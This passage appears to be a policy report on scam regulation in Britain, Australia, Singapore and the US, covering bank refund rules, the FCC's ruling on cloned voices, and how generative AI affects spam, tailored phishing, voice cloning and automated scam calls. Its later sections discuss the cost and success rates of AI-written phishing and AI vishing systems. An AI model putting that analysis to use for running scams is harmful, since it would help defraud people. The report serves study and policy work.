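In Britain, a scam in which the victim sends the money is called "authorised push payment" fraud. For years victims had little protection because they had approved the payment themselves. Many large banks signed a voluntary refund code. In 2023 its members returned 68 percent of their customers' losses, while most other firms returned 17 percent. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory from October 7, 2024.

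If a caller posing as a bank's fraud team persuades a woman to move £10,000 to a "safe" account, her bank must normally refund her within five business days, though it may keep up to £100. Her bank then recovers half of the refund from the bank that held the criminal's account. If she had lost £100,000, she could claim no more than £85,000.

The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money within Britain. It excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who ignored warnings or was otherwise too careless, unless a vulnerability made it harder for the customer to resist the scam.

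If the rule works, it does so by giving banks a reason to stop the payment, because a refund costs the scammer nothing. The bigger change was for receiving banks, which had rarely had to pay and so had little financial reason to look for criminals' accounts among their customers.

### British losses before and after

The trade association UK Finance publishes the longest series. The table comes from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) and, for the latest half-year, Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

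| Period | Bank-transfer fraud, £ million | Of which investment scams | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 583.2 | 171.7 | 44% |
| 2022 | 485.2 | 114.1 | 59% |
| 2023 | 459.7 | 107.8 | 62% |
| 2024 | 484.0 | 158.1 | 56% |
| 2025 | 576.4 | 221.5 | 61% |
| First half of 2026 | 316.0 | 126.3 | 65% |

On these figures, losses rose by a quarter between 2023 and 2025 and were still rising in 2026. But Frontier Economics, which the PSR hired to evaluate the rule, estimates that losses on Faster Payments, the main British transfer system, were 21 percent (£73 million a year) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023 (*Independent evaluation of APP scam policies*, 2026).

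UK Finance records a scam when the bank closes the case and includes large companies and payments abroad, while Frontier Economics records it on the day the money moved and includes only scams reported within six months. The six-month limit makes the periods comparable but leaves out many investment scams, which victims take about 18 months on average to report, according to one claims firm. Many of the investment losses that UK Finance counted in 2025 therefore probably date from before the rule.

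Delay explains less of the 2026 increase. Purchase scams, in which a buyer pays for goods that never arrive, are usually discovered much sooner. They made up about 69 percent of the 138,345 cases in the first half of 2026. That is roughly 95,000 cases, compared with an average of 88,000 per half-year in 2025. Frontier Economics also found that the number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams.

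Every bank came under the rule on the same day, so the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison. They looked at whether the banks that stood to lose the most money improved the most. Among receiving banks, the five with the highest fraud rates beforehand cut those rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23 percent. Banks also said in interviews that the prospect of paying had sped up their spending on fraud controls.

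This is decent evidence that the rule had an effect, but it probably overstates the size. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have less in the next even if nothing changes. UK Finance's total also fell by 21 percent between 2021 and 2023, before refunds became compulsory, so a change of that size can happen without this rule. But fraud might have grown without it.

Refunds are easier to judge. Frontier Economics found that banks returned 65 percent of losses after the rule, up from 54 percent. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* gives the regulator's figure of 88 percent, which leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible. The PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* warns against direct comparison with earlier data. A victim's chances also depend on the bank. The share returned ranged from 21 to 94 percent across banks,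 though part of that range reflects differences in how firms record cases. *One year of the bank transfer fraud scheme* (2025), from the British consumer group Which?, reports that staff at some banks wrongly told victims they were not eligible.

### Fraud outside the rule

Bank-transfer scams that sent money abroad cost personal customers about £21 million in 2023 and £60 million in 2025. Losses had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, so the refund rule may have pushed some criminals toward foreign accounts. Transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but the rise began in 2023, well before refunds became compulsory.

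Whether the rule was worth its cost depends on how much of this it caused. Frontier Economics puts banks' extra spending at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding an assumed £18 million for scams that victims have not yet reported, and subtracting the whole £39 million increase in foreign scams, changes this to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. The evaluators think the true figure is positive because they expect that fraud would have grown without the rule. That is reasonable, but they could not estimate the growth.

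### The banks' complaint

Banks object most to paying alone. UK Finance says banks are the only sector that must reimburse customers, although 66 percent of cases in 2025 began online and 17 percent through phone networks. It wants online marketplaces to verify sellers, and it wants technology and phone companies to help pay for fraud prevention. It also argues that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud", because the stolen money still reaches organized gangs.

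The PSR agrees that technology and phone companies must do their part, and plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use. But every bank-transfer scam needs a payment, whichever website or phone call came first. This puts banks in a similar position to the card networks that could close spam-advertised shops' accounts, except that the customer here insists on paying. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer but cannot remove the fake advertisement, and making only banks pay gives nobody else a reason to remove it.

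Frontier Economics found little sign that guaranteed refunds made customers careless or tempted them to invent scams, as some critics had feared. Banks rejected about 3 percent of claims by value for lack of caution and 0.5 percent as false. Some banks suspect that more claims are invented than they can prove. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 percent of consumers had heard of the refund rule, so carelessness may grow as more people learn about it.

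Total refunds did not change, because higher refund rates offset lower losses, but the cost was spread unevenly across firms. One firm's annual refunds rose by 2.6 percent of its revenue. Smaller firms also worry about facing a few very large claims.

### Australia's code and its unfinished Act

Australia started with phone companies. An industry code has required them to detect, trace and block scam calls since December 2020 and scam texts since July 2022. According to FST Media's *ACMA*, they must also check organizations that send texts under a name, and send the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), a quarterly report on what they block.

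Bragg (2022), in *Crackdown sees more than half a billion scam calls blocked*, counted 549 million blocked calls by May 2022. ACMA's *Action on scams, spam and telemarketing* (2025) gives more than 2.6 billion by mid-2025, along with 936.7 million blocked texts. These totals do not show how many calls got through. When a television host asked the communications minister how many had, she replied that the blocked total gave "a sense of the scale of the problem" (Australian Department of Infrastructure, *Interview, Natalie Barr and Matt Shirvington, Sunrise*).

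Companies blocked more than 256 million calls in one quarter of 2023 but only 109.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to ACMA (2026). Complaints to ACMA about scam calls also fell, from 14,107 in 2020/21 to 1,281 in 2024/25, or by 91 percent, according to the trade publication Commsrisk. Fewer scam attempts would explain both declines. If blocking had fallen because scammers had learned to evade the filters, complaints should have risen.

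Australia had no comparison group either, and complaints can fall because people stop reporting calls, as may have happened with American Do Not Call complaints. But the Australian drop is much steeper and continued for four years, making it the most encouraging phone figure in the three countries.

The penalties that phone companies pay for breaking the rules go to the government and do not compensate customers. ACMA's *Action on scams, spam and telemarketing* (2026) reports over A$3.3 million in penalties in the last quarter of 2025 for breaches that let fraudsters steal from consumers.

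Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act, passed in February 2025, goes further. It requires companies in designated sectors to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, and the government named banks, phone companies and certain online platforms as the first to be covered. The maximum penalty for the most serious breaches is about A$52.7 million, three times the benefit gained, or 30 percent of turnover during the breach, whichever is greatest. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, first by complaining to the company, then through an ombudsman or a court. If several companies failed, they may have to share the cost.

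Consumer groups wanted automatic refunds on the British model, but the banks opposed them. The government chose to spread responsibility across the three sectors instead. This addresses the British banks' complaint, but victims have to show that a company failed to meet its duties, and most of the evidence is in the companies' records.

The Act's duties apply to a sector only after the minister designates it. In late November 2025, nine months after the Act passed, the Treasury was still consulting on the designations. Reported scam losses had already fallen from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to about A$2 billion in 2024, so the Act cannot have caused the decline.

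### Singapore's register and its order of payment

A company's texts can show a name instead of a phone number. Phones group texts by name, so a scam text sent under a bank's name may appear directly below the bank's real ones. In December 2021, scammers used this trick on customers of OCBC, a Singaporean bank. About 790 people lost S$13.7 million, and OCBC eventually repaid them all.

Singapore opened a register of sender names in 2022 and made it compulsory on January 31, 2023. An organization must prove its identity to register a name, and phones show texts from unregistered names as "Likely-SCAM". The register stops criminals from sending texts under a bank's name, but they can still text from an ordinary number.

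Singapore's phone regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, reported that text scams fell 64 percent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The register was not yet compulsory, so the fall shows at most what voluntary registration and other measures achieved. The comparison also starts from the quarter of the OCBC attack, which makes later quarters look better. Australia has since prepared a similar register, with a launch date of July 1, 2026.

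The Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 16, 2024, settles who pays for certain phishing losses. It asks two questions in a fixed order:

1. Did the bank neglect one of its duties? These include a 12-hour wait before someone can make high-risk changes with a newly activated security token, instant alerts about payments, a "kill switch" that lets customers freeze their accounts, and checks for accounts that are emptying quickly. If it did, the bank bears the whole loss.
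2. If the bank did everything required, did the phone company neglect one of its own? It must accept named texts only from authorized senders and filter out texts with known malicious links. If it did not, the phone company bears the loss.

In Singapore, a bank that failed its duties must cover the loss first because it holds the money. If the bank and the network both met their duties, the customer bears the loss but can still take the dispute to mediation. These rules give each company a clear list of things to do, while the British rule makes a bank pay even if its controls were good. But a company that completes Singapore's list owes nothing, even if criminals find a method that isn't on it.

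The framework is also narrow, covering only cases in which a victim enters login details on a fake website and the criminal then makes the payment. It excludes scams in which the victim sends the money, which made up more than four-fifths of Singapore's scam cases in 2024. For those, a 2025 law lets the police order banks to restrict a victim's account temporarily, even if the victim doesn't believe they are being scammed.

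### From phone numbers to apps

Scam texts became harder to send in Singapore, but police-recorded scam cases rose from 31,728 in 2022 to 46,563 in 2023 and 51,501 in 2024, when losses reached S$1.1 billion. Many began on messaging apps and social media, which the register of text-message names does not cover. Cases fell by about a quarter in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. These totals are not enough to tell whether the same criminals switched channels, since online shopping and social media scams were growing in many countries.

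Britain has better data on the channels scammers use, though banks rely on victims to say where a scam began. UK Finance attributed 45 percent of bank-transfer losses to phone networks in 2022 and 28 percent in 2025. Applied to total losses, those shares amount to a fall in phone losses from about £218 million to £161 million. Meanwhile, losses of unknown origin grew from about £19 million to £138 million. If half of the unknown losses in 2025 began with a call or text, phone losses did not fall.

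Figures for the latest half-year are also evidence against a lasting shift away from the phone. Business Quarter reports that phone networks and online platforms each accounted for 33 percent of losses, although 58 percent of cases came from online platforms and only 16 percent from phone networks.

Ofcom's number rules do not cover calls over WhatsApp, and Singapore's framework assigns no share of the loss to messaging apps. Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers and protect consumers and businesses* (2026) sets out further limits on scam texts, which could give criminals another reason to use apps. Of the three countries' payment schemes, only the Australian Act was written to make messaging services pay.

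## The FCC's ruling on AI-generated voices

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there answered calls from what sounded like President Biden. The voice was a clone, generated by software to resemble his, and it suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election. On February 8, the FCC declared that the TCPA, the 1991 robocall statute, already covered such voices.

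### How the FCC read the 1991 Act

The TCPA restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" but defines neither term. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial "because a person is not speaking", and that a call in which AI software plays recorded clips uses a prerecorded voice. The agency also relied on its 2020 decision about soundboards, systems that let a call-center worker click on recorded phrases instead of talking. It had held that the worker's presence on the line made no difference, and it applied the same logic to AI that converses with the person called. None of the companies and officials who filed comments opposed these conclusions.

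The FCC could move quickly because it was interpreting the Act rather than writing a new rule, which normally requires a published proposal, a comment period and a final vote. A declaratory ruling only states what existing law means, and the law firm Cooley (2024) points out that this one therefore took effect at once.

The FCC had also begun studying the issue before the Biden calls. It opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on November 16, 2023, and wrote then that voice cloning appeared to fall under the Act. On January 16, five days before the calls, twenty-six state attorneys general urged it to confirm that reading. The commissioners adopted the ruling on February 2, twelve days after the calls, and released it six days later. The ruling itself mentions the New Hampshire calls only in a footnote, although Commissioner Geoffrey Starks discussed them in a separate statement. The calls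 probably sped up a decision the FCC would have reached anyway.

### AI calls need consent

Under the FCC's ruling, a company may call with an AI voice if the person called has agreed to artificial-voice calls, just as with a recording. For example, a pharmacy whose customers have agreed to recorded reminders can have an AI voice read them instead. Many reports nevertheless said that the FCC had banned AI robocalls. The agency invited the mistake by heading its press release "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal" (FCC, 2024), and lawyers repeated it in summaries such as Steptoe's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice-Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) corrects the mistake.

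The other rules for recorded calls apply too. The message must open by identifying whoever is responsible for it, and an advertisement must offer a way to opt out. FCC rules also require written consent for marketing calls, though the Fifth Circuit has since rejected that requirement for calls to mobile phones. Callers do not have to say that the voice is AI-generated.

The ruling made it easier for state attorneys general to bring cases over calls that use cloned voices. They could already prosecute such calls as scams, but they had to prove the scam. Now they can base a case on the lack of consent alone.

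Under an exemption dating from 1992, the FCC lets noncommercial callers play artificial or recorded messages to home landlines without consent, currently up to three times in 30 days. Election campaigns can therefore use AI voices in these calls, as long as they identify themselves and let people opt out. The Biden calls would have been unlawful even on a landline, because the caller hid his identity by using somebody else's number.

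### Who paid for the Biden calls

The caller was Steve Kramer, a political consultant, who said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that originated the calls, had given them an A-level attestation, which certifies that the caller has the right to use the number. In August 2024 Lingo settled with the FCC for $1 million, half of what the agency had first proposed. It also agreed to give A-level attestations only to calls from numbers it had itself assigned to the caller, and to check its customers' identities against independent records.

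The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, or about $1,500 for each of the 3,978 calls that Lingo had signed. It relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, because the calls displayed a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The largest penalty in the case therefore did not depend on the AI ruling, and a human impressionist who spoofed the same number would have been just as liable.

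The TCPA had also worked against election robocalls that didn't use AI. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent recordings to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA in 2023.

There is no public sign that Kramer has paid, and the government seldom manages to collect fines from robocallers.

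New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His defense argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognize it. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. His acquittal on the state charges did not cancel the federal fine.

The League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters had also sued Kramer and the companies that handled the calls. Kramer still faced civil damages under federal law after the acquittal, according to the Associated Press report *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026). But because the TCPA fixes damages, a suit by three voters exposes a caller to thousands of dollars in damages rather than millions. The phone company was the easiest party to make pay because it needed the FCC's goodwill to stay in business.

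### AI agents, disguised voices and texts

AI agents that could hold a live phone conversation were rare when the FCC ruled, but its reasoning covers them. The agency wrote that the Act allows no exception for technology presented as equivalent to a live agent. So a sales call from a bot that answers questions needs the same consent as a prerecorded one.

The law is less clear when a caller speaks through software that changes his voice. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) notes that the rules apply even if a live agent on the call controls the artificial voice. That covers a worker who types words for a cloned voice to read. But a caller who only disguises his voice is still speaking every word, and the FCC called cloned voices artificial because no person is speaking. A call center that uses software to soften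 its workers' accents could therefore argue that their voices are not artificial, and so could a scammer who uses it to sound like the victim's grandson. I expect a court to be more sympathetic to the call center, though the Act gives no obvious basis for treating them differently.

Judges have said little about AI voices so far. In *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), the Ninth Circuit described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence". The FCC cited that remark, but the case was about marketing texts, not AI voices. In 2026 a court dismissed a claim because the plaintiff had heard only a live human voice on the line, according to the National Law Review. The FCC's ruling still carries weight with trial judges, but since the Supreme Court's *McLaughlin* decision they no longer have to follow it.

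AI-written texts fall outside the voice rule. Manatt's *Chatbot Not a Voice for TCPA Purposes* describes a man who received texts from Mya, a chatbot used by the staffing company Adecco. He argued that Mya had a metaphorical "voice" because it was designed to seem human. A California court disagreed. TCPAWorld's *CASE DISMISSED* (2026) reports that a Texas court also dismissed a claim over "two pre-recorded text messages" in June 2026, though that plaintiff had no lawyer and did not answer the motion to dismiss.

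Even a text that includes a voice recording may fall outside the FCC's ruling. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, about a political text with a video attached. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are "Calls" Under the TCPA* (2026) explains that the text counted as a call, but not as one made with a recorded voice, because the recipient had to press play. By that logic, a campaign could text voters a clip of a cloned voice without the consent it would need to play the same clip in a phone call.

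The Act's autodialer rule applies to texts, but since the *Duguid* decision it has covered hardly any senders. In May 2026, Joe Shields petitioned the FCC to widen the rule by treating a system as an autodialer if a person merely clicks "send" to release thousands of texts an hour. The FCC asked for comments on the proposal in September.

### The 2024 disclosure proposal

In August 2024 the FCC tried to add AI-specific rules. All five commissioners voted for the proposal, which the FCC (2024) published under almost the same title as the ruling. It had four main parts:

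- A company asking for consent to artificial-voice calls would have to say that these might include AI-generated ones.
- A caller using an AI voice would have to disclose it at the start of the call.
- Autodialed texts with AI-written content would need a similar notice when the recipient gave consent.
- People with speech or hearing disabilities could use artificial voices to make calls without the Act's consent requirement.

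The exemption would fix a side effect of the existing rules, which, read literally, require consent when someone who cannot speak uses a computer voice to call a friend's mobile phone. The FCC expected few such calls and saw little threat to privacy, but it asked whether scammers might abuse the exemption.

The definition of an AI-generated call was more problematic because it included any voice or text produced with "computational technology or other machine learning", which could cover the basic text-to-speech software that clinics have used for years. The FCC asked whether the definition was too broad, and whether it needed one, given that the Act already covered artificial voices. It also asked whether companies would need new consent from customers who had agreed to recorded calls before AI was a consideration.

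The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024) opposed the proposal as "overly broad and arbitrary", arguing that the rules would burden protected speech without dealing with deceptive calls. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2024) strongly supported both disclosure and explicit consent for interactive AI calls. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) suggested a narrower rule, covering only calls that interact with the person or clone somebody's voice to misrepresent who is calling. Those calls are the most likely to fool people, and the narrower rule would not affect the clinic's reminders. Industry groups wanted no new rules yet, according to Communications Daily's *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024).

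The consultants were right that a label does little against criminals. Most senders of sexually explicit spam left out the warning that the CAN-SPAM Act required, and a scammer who uses AI to imitate a grandson won't disclose it. Disclosure would mainly help people who get calls from companies they already deal with, such as an insurer, and who may want to know whether the voice is a real person's.

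Brendan Carr, who had voted for the proposal with reservations, became the FCC's chairman in January 2025. The agency appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal, so the exemption for disabled callers has stalled along with the disclosure rules, even though it drew far less opposition.

### The Club for Growth petition

The next attempt to change the rules sought to loosen them. On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to let callers use recorded or AI voices for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without consent. Four days later the agency published *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). Comments were due on October 5 and replies on October 19, about two weeks before the midterm elections on November 3.

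The permission would cover all callers, whatever their politics. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions, which match those for landlines: no more than three calls from the same caller in 30 days, an automated opt-out, and a do-not-call list kept by each caller. The recipient could not be charged for the call.

The Club for Growth argues mainly on free-speech grounds. The FCC already exempts some calls to mobile phones, such as package-delivery notices, from the consent rule. In the ABC News version of Swenson's story (2026), David McIntosh, the group's president, argued that talking to voters deserves at least as much constitutional protection as those notices. The group also says that AI callers could reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate.

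The comparison with deliveries is weaker than it sounds, because people who get a delivery call have usually ordered something. The AAPC made the constitutional argument in 2020, when it asked the Supreme Court to strike down the TCPA's restrictions on calls to mobile phones because they limited political speech. The Court agreed that Congress could not favor one subject by exempting calls to collect government debts, but it removed that exemption and kept the restrictions, which still applied to political callers. An exemption for political calls would raise the same problem, because it would also favor one subject.

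Opponents doubt that the limits would protect anyone. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, points out that the cap applies to each caller separately and that there are many campaigns and political committees. If 20 of them used their full allowance, a voter could get 60 lawful AI calls in the month before an election. Callers would also have ten days to act on an opt-out, but this matters less than Rouzer suggests because the cap would still limit each caller to two more calls.

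Others worry about what the voices would say. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three sitting commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told Swenson that an AI agent could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate a voter. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, raised privacy concerns, since voters might not know what an agent does with what they tell it. Some state and federal laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, but Harper thinks dropping the consent requirement could weaken a major deterrent.

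I think he is right, because consent is much easier to check than truth. To prove that an AI agent misled one voter in a private conversation, a prosecutor needs a recording and a theory of what the caller intended. To prove a breach of the consent rule, she needs only the call record and the caller's failure to show that the voter agreed. The exemption would rule out this simpler case for the sort of call Kramer made, although his spoofing would still be illegal.

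In its reply comments, EPIC urged the FCC to deny the petition entirely. The petition was still pending on October 30, four days before the election, and the FCC appears not to have ruled on it since. If so, the consent rule stayed in force for the midterms. The request was not limited to one election, so a later decision could still affect the 2028 campaign.

### Rule lag and effect lag

The FCC responded less than three weeks after the Biden calls. But by March 2023, about eleven months before the ruling, newspapers were already reporting scam calls that used cloned voices to imitate relatives in distress. Even so, the rule lag was arguably zero, because the ruling confirmed what the Act already meant. The calls were unlawful from the start, and the delay affected only how sure prosecutors and phone companies could be of that.

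The FCC could rule quickly only because the wording Congress chose in 1991 happened to fit cloned voices. The agency just had to resolve doubt about how an old rule applies, the second kind of problem Bennett Moses describes. Where it needed a new rule, as with disclosure, it has produced nothing binding in more than two years.

Nobody has shown that AI-voice calls fell after the FCC's 2024 ruling. Neither YouMail's estimates nor the complaint totals separate AI voices from ordinary recordings. Unwanted robocalls rose in 2025, but that increase doesn't show whether AI-voice calls fell. Counting robocalls may also get harder, because YouMail recognizes them partly by the sound of the recording, and its software has less to match when an AI agent says something different on every call.

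There is also little reason to think the ruling deterred criminals. Recorded scam calls made without consent were already illegal, so switching to a cloned voice changed neither the penalty nor the chance of being caught. The ruling is more likely to have affected companies considering AI agents for sales calls, because it made clear that they would face the same class actions as companies that use recordings. Neither YouMail nor the FCC can measure that effect, because they can't count calls that were never made.

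## What generative AI changes for spam and phone scams

Bulk spam cost almost nothing to send before generative AI, so cheaper writing barely changes c, the cost per message in the profit formula. Generative AI could greatly lower the cost of writing a message for one person and of holding a live phone conversation, which used to need a human caller. The share of people who pay, r, could also rise if the messages become more convincing.

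### Who writes the spam

The best measurement of AI's role in spam comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the email-security company Barracuda. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) calls their study the first academic work to quantify that role. The team trained software to recognize AI-written text in junk and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Because nobody labels such emails as human- or AI-written, the researchers assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails to check how often the software wrongly flagged human writing.

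By April 2025, AI was writing an estimated 51 percent of spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The figure was only 14 percent for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. Both shares have probably risen since. The estimates cover only emails that Barracuda detected, and the ones it missed may differ.

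The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human-written ones, but they put no more pressure on the reader. Some were reworded copies of a single message, which suggests that senders were testing which version got past filters. Barracuda concluded that attackers mainly use AI to polish their emails rather than to change their tactics.

AI went from writing almost no spam to writing half of it without an obvious rise in spam's share of email, which makes sense if writing the text was never a major expense. *Send to which account?* (2025) does cite a security vendor's report of a 1,265 percent rise in malicious phishing emails, which news coverage linked to ChatGPT, but that figure doesn't show whether people or AI wrote them.

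### Emails written for one person

Researchers test phishing emails by sending harmless ones and counting how many recipients click the link. In an early trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), emails designed by human experts drew far more clicks than those written by AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) then tested AI spear phishing, in which each email is tailored to its recipient. The largest trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), sent emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training.

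| Trial | People | Generic email | AI-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails* (not tailored) | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues (tailored) | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues (tailored) | 7,700 | about 4% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The tie between AI and experts in the second trial is weak evidence that they are equally good. With about 25 people per group, a result of 54 percent could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 70 percent. In the German trial, the human writer did clearly better than the AI, although only 99 people received the human-written emails. The AI emails came from small open models that the team ran on its own hardware, so the best current models would probably do better. The staff had also had phishing training and knew that another exercise was coming.

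Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring emails almost tripled the click rate, but the groups they compared were different. Everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, and most who got a generic one had none. The team also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. About 6 percent of them clicked on average, with subgroups ranging from 3.3 to 7.6 percent. The click rate for tailored emails was about 1.7 times as high as that group's.

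More information about a person did not help the AI. Recipients with the longest online profiles clicked least, and the researchers found that the AI used fewer concrete details from long profiles. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also suggests that specific details matter. Seven of the ten AI-written emails that people rated most suspicious had weak personalization, compared with two of the ten rated least suspicious. However, people who say an email looks genuine may still not click. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) warns that cheap production doesn't make every message equally convincing.

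### What a click has to be worth

The human expert in the German trial spent seven minutes on each email. At $30 an hour, that is $3.50 per email, while the AI emails cost less than 3 cents each. But 3 cents is about 375 times the retail price of sending an ordinary spam email in 2008. Whether AI makes a tailored campaign profitable therefore depends on whether the sender used to write tailored emails by hand or send bulk spam.

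For a bulk spammer, 1,000 tailored emails would cost about $30 and bring about 100 clicks. The same number of generic emails would cost a few cents and bring about 59 clicks from similar people. Each of the 41 extra clicks would cost roughly 73 cents. The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign earned about 26 cents per site visit, so tailoring its emails would have lost money.

Victims of business email compromise who reported it to the FBI in 2025 lost an average of about $123,000, so tailoring the emails pays even if only one extra click in 100,000 leads to a loss of that size. Yet in April 2025, AI was writing a much smaller share of these emails than of ordinary spam. One likely reason is that a criminal who expects to steal $123,000 could always afford seven minutes of a person's time. The largest change may come in scams worth a few hundred or a few thousand dollars per victim, which used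 to be too small to justify individual attention.

### Cloned voices

Cloning a voice is cheap. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the man who made the fake Biden recording for the New Hampshire calls was paid $150, and that the service he used offered cloning from $5 a month.

They used the same service to clone 220 speakers and tested the results on 604 listeners. In one experiment, people heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They said yes about 80 percent of the time when one clip was a clone of the other speaker, but when the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes to only 11 percent of pairs. In the other experiment, listeners judged whether a single voice was real. They recognized 61 percent of the clones as AI, compared with the 50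 percent expected from guessing, but also mistook about a third of the real voices for AI.

A parent knows a child's voice better than these listeners knew a stranger's, which should make a clone easier to spot. Longer clips also helped people recognize AI, and most clips in the test lasted only a few seconds. But a frightened parent on a poor phone line is not listening for clues. In a second study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones sounded realistic but not more human than real people, unlike some AI-generated faces, which look more human than real ones.

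### Replacing the caller

A scam often depends on conversation, which a recording in a cloned voice can't provide. In an early test of whether AI can hold such conversations, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that phones people and talks to them, described in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. They asked 240 volunteers to play employees of an invented company who held sensitive information. The system got such information from 52 percent of them. The rate was 77 percent among volunteers who had received no warning and 33 percent among those who had received the strongest warning. These rates are probably higher than they would be in real life, because the volunteers had nothing to lose by revealing invented secrets. The study also had no human callers try the same task for comparison.

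The system cost between $0.50 and $1.16 per successful call, depending on how well the person had been warned. Multiplying each cost by the matching success rate gives about 38 cents per attempted call. A human caller who earns $3 an hour and makes eight calls an hour costs about the same. At 2024 prices, AI had little cost advantage over badly paid workers abroad. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia use trafficked people as forced labor, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and may pay them even less. AI's advantage was that one operator could start thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. Its price has probably fallen since, and its conversation has improved.

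AI may also be more persuasive. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a seven-day experiment on romance scams, participants got to know an AI partner and a human partner who followed the same instructions. At the end, 46 percent did what the AI asked, compared with 18 percent for the human. If that held for real scams, r would be about two and a half times as high. But the human was following a script, and an experienced scammer might do better.

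### AI in the fraud statistics

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its 2025 figures, published in April 2026, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. The table compares these losses with all losses reported to the FBI.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses, $ million | All losses, $ million | AI-related share |
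|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 632 | 8,649 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 30 | 3,047 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 19 | 2,135 | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 19 | 929 | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 7 | 798 | 0.9% |
| All reported crime | 893 | 20,877 | 4.3% |

The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. That presumably includes complaints from people who paid for a fake "AI trading" program, even if the scammer never used AI, but it leaves out people who wired money after reading an AI-written email unless they suspected AI. The FBI says the gap between the $632 million for AI-related investment fraud and the total for all investment fraud shows that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most investment fraud didn't use AI.

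The figures are also a poor guide to voice cloning. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a loved one in trouble. That is small given the publicity these scams get, but families may be too embarrassed to report them. People aged 60 and over accounted for 39 percent of AI-related losses, close to their 37 percent share of all losses, so the complaints are not evidence that scammers use AI against them in particular.

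The official statistics cannot yet show whether AI has increased fraud. There is no earlier year to compare with, and the FTC's figures for phone-scam losses and UK Finance's for bank-transfer losses do not separate AI cases from the others.

### Controls that read the message

Generative AI will probably weaken controls that look for repeated words or sounds more than those that check who sent a message, how it traveled, or where the money went.

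| Control | What it inspects | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Wording | Every message can be different |
| App that recognizes recordings | Sound | An AI agent need not repeat itself |
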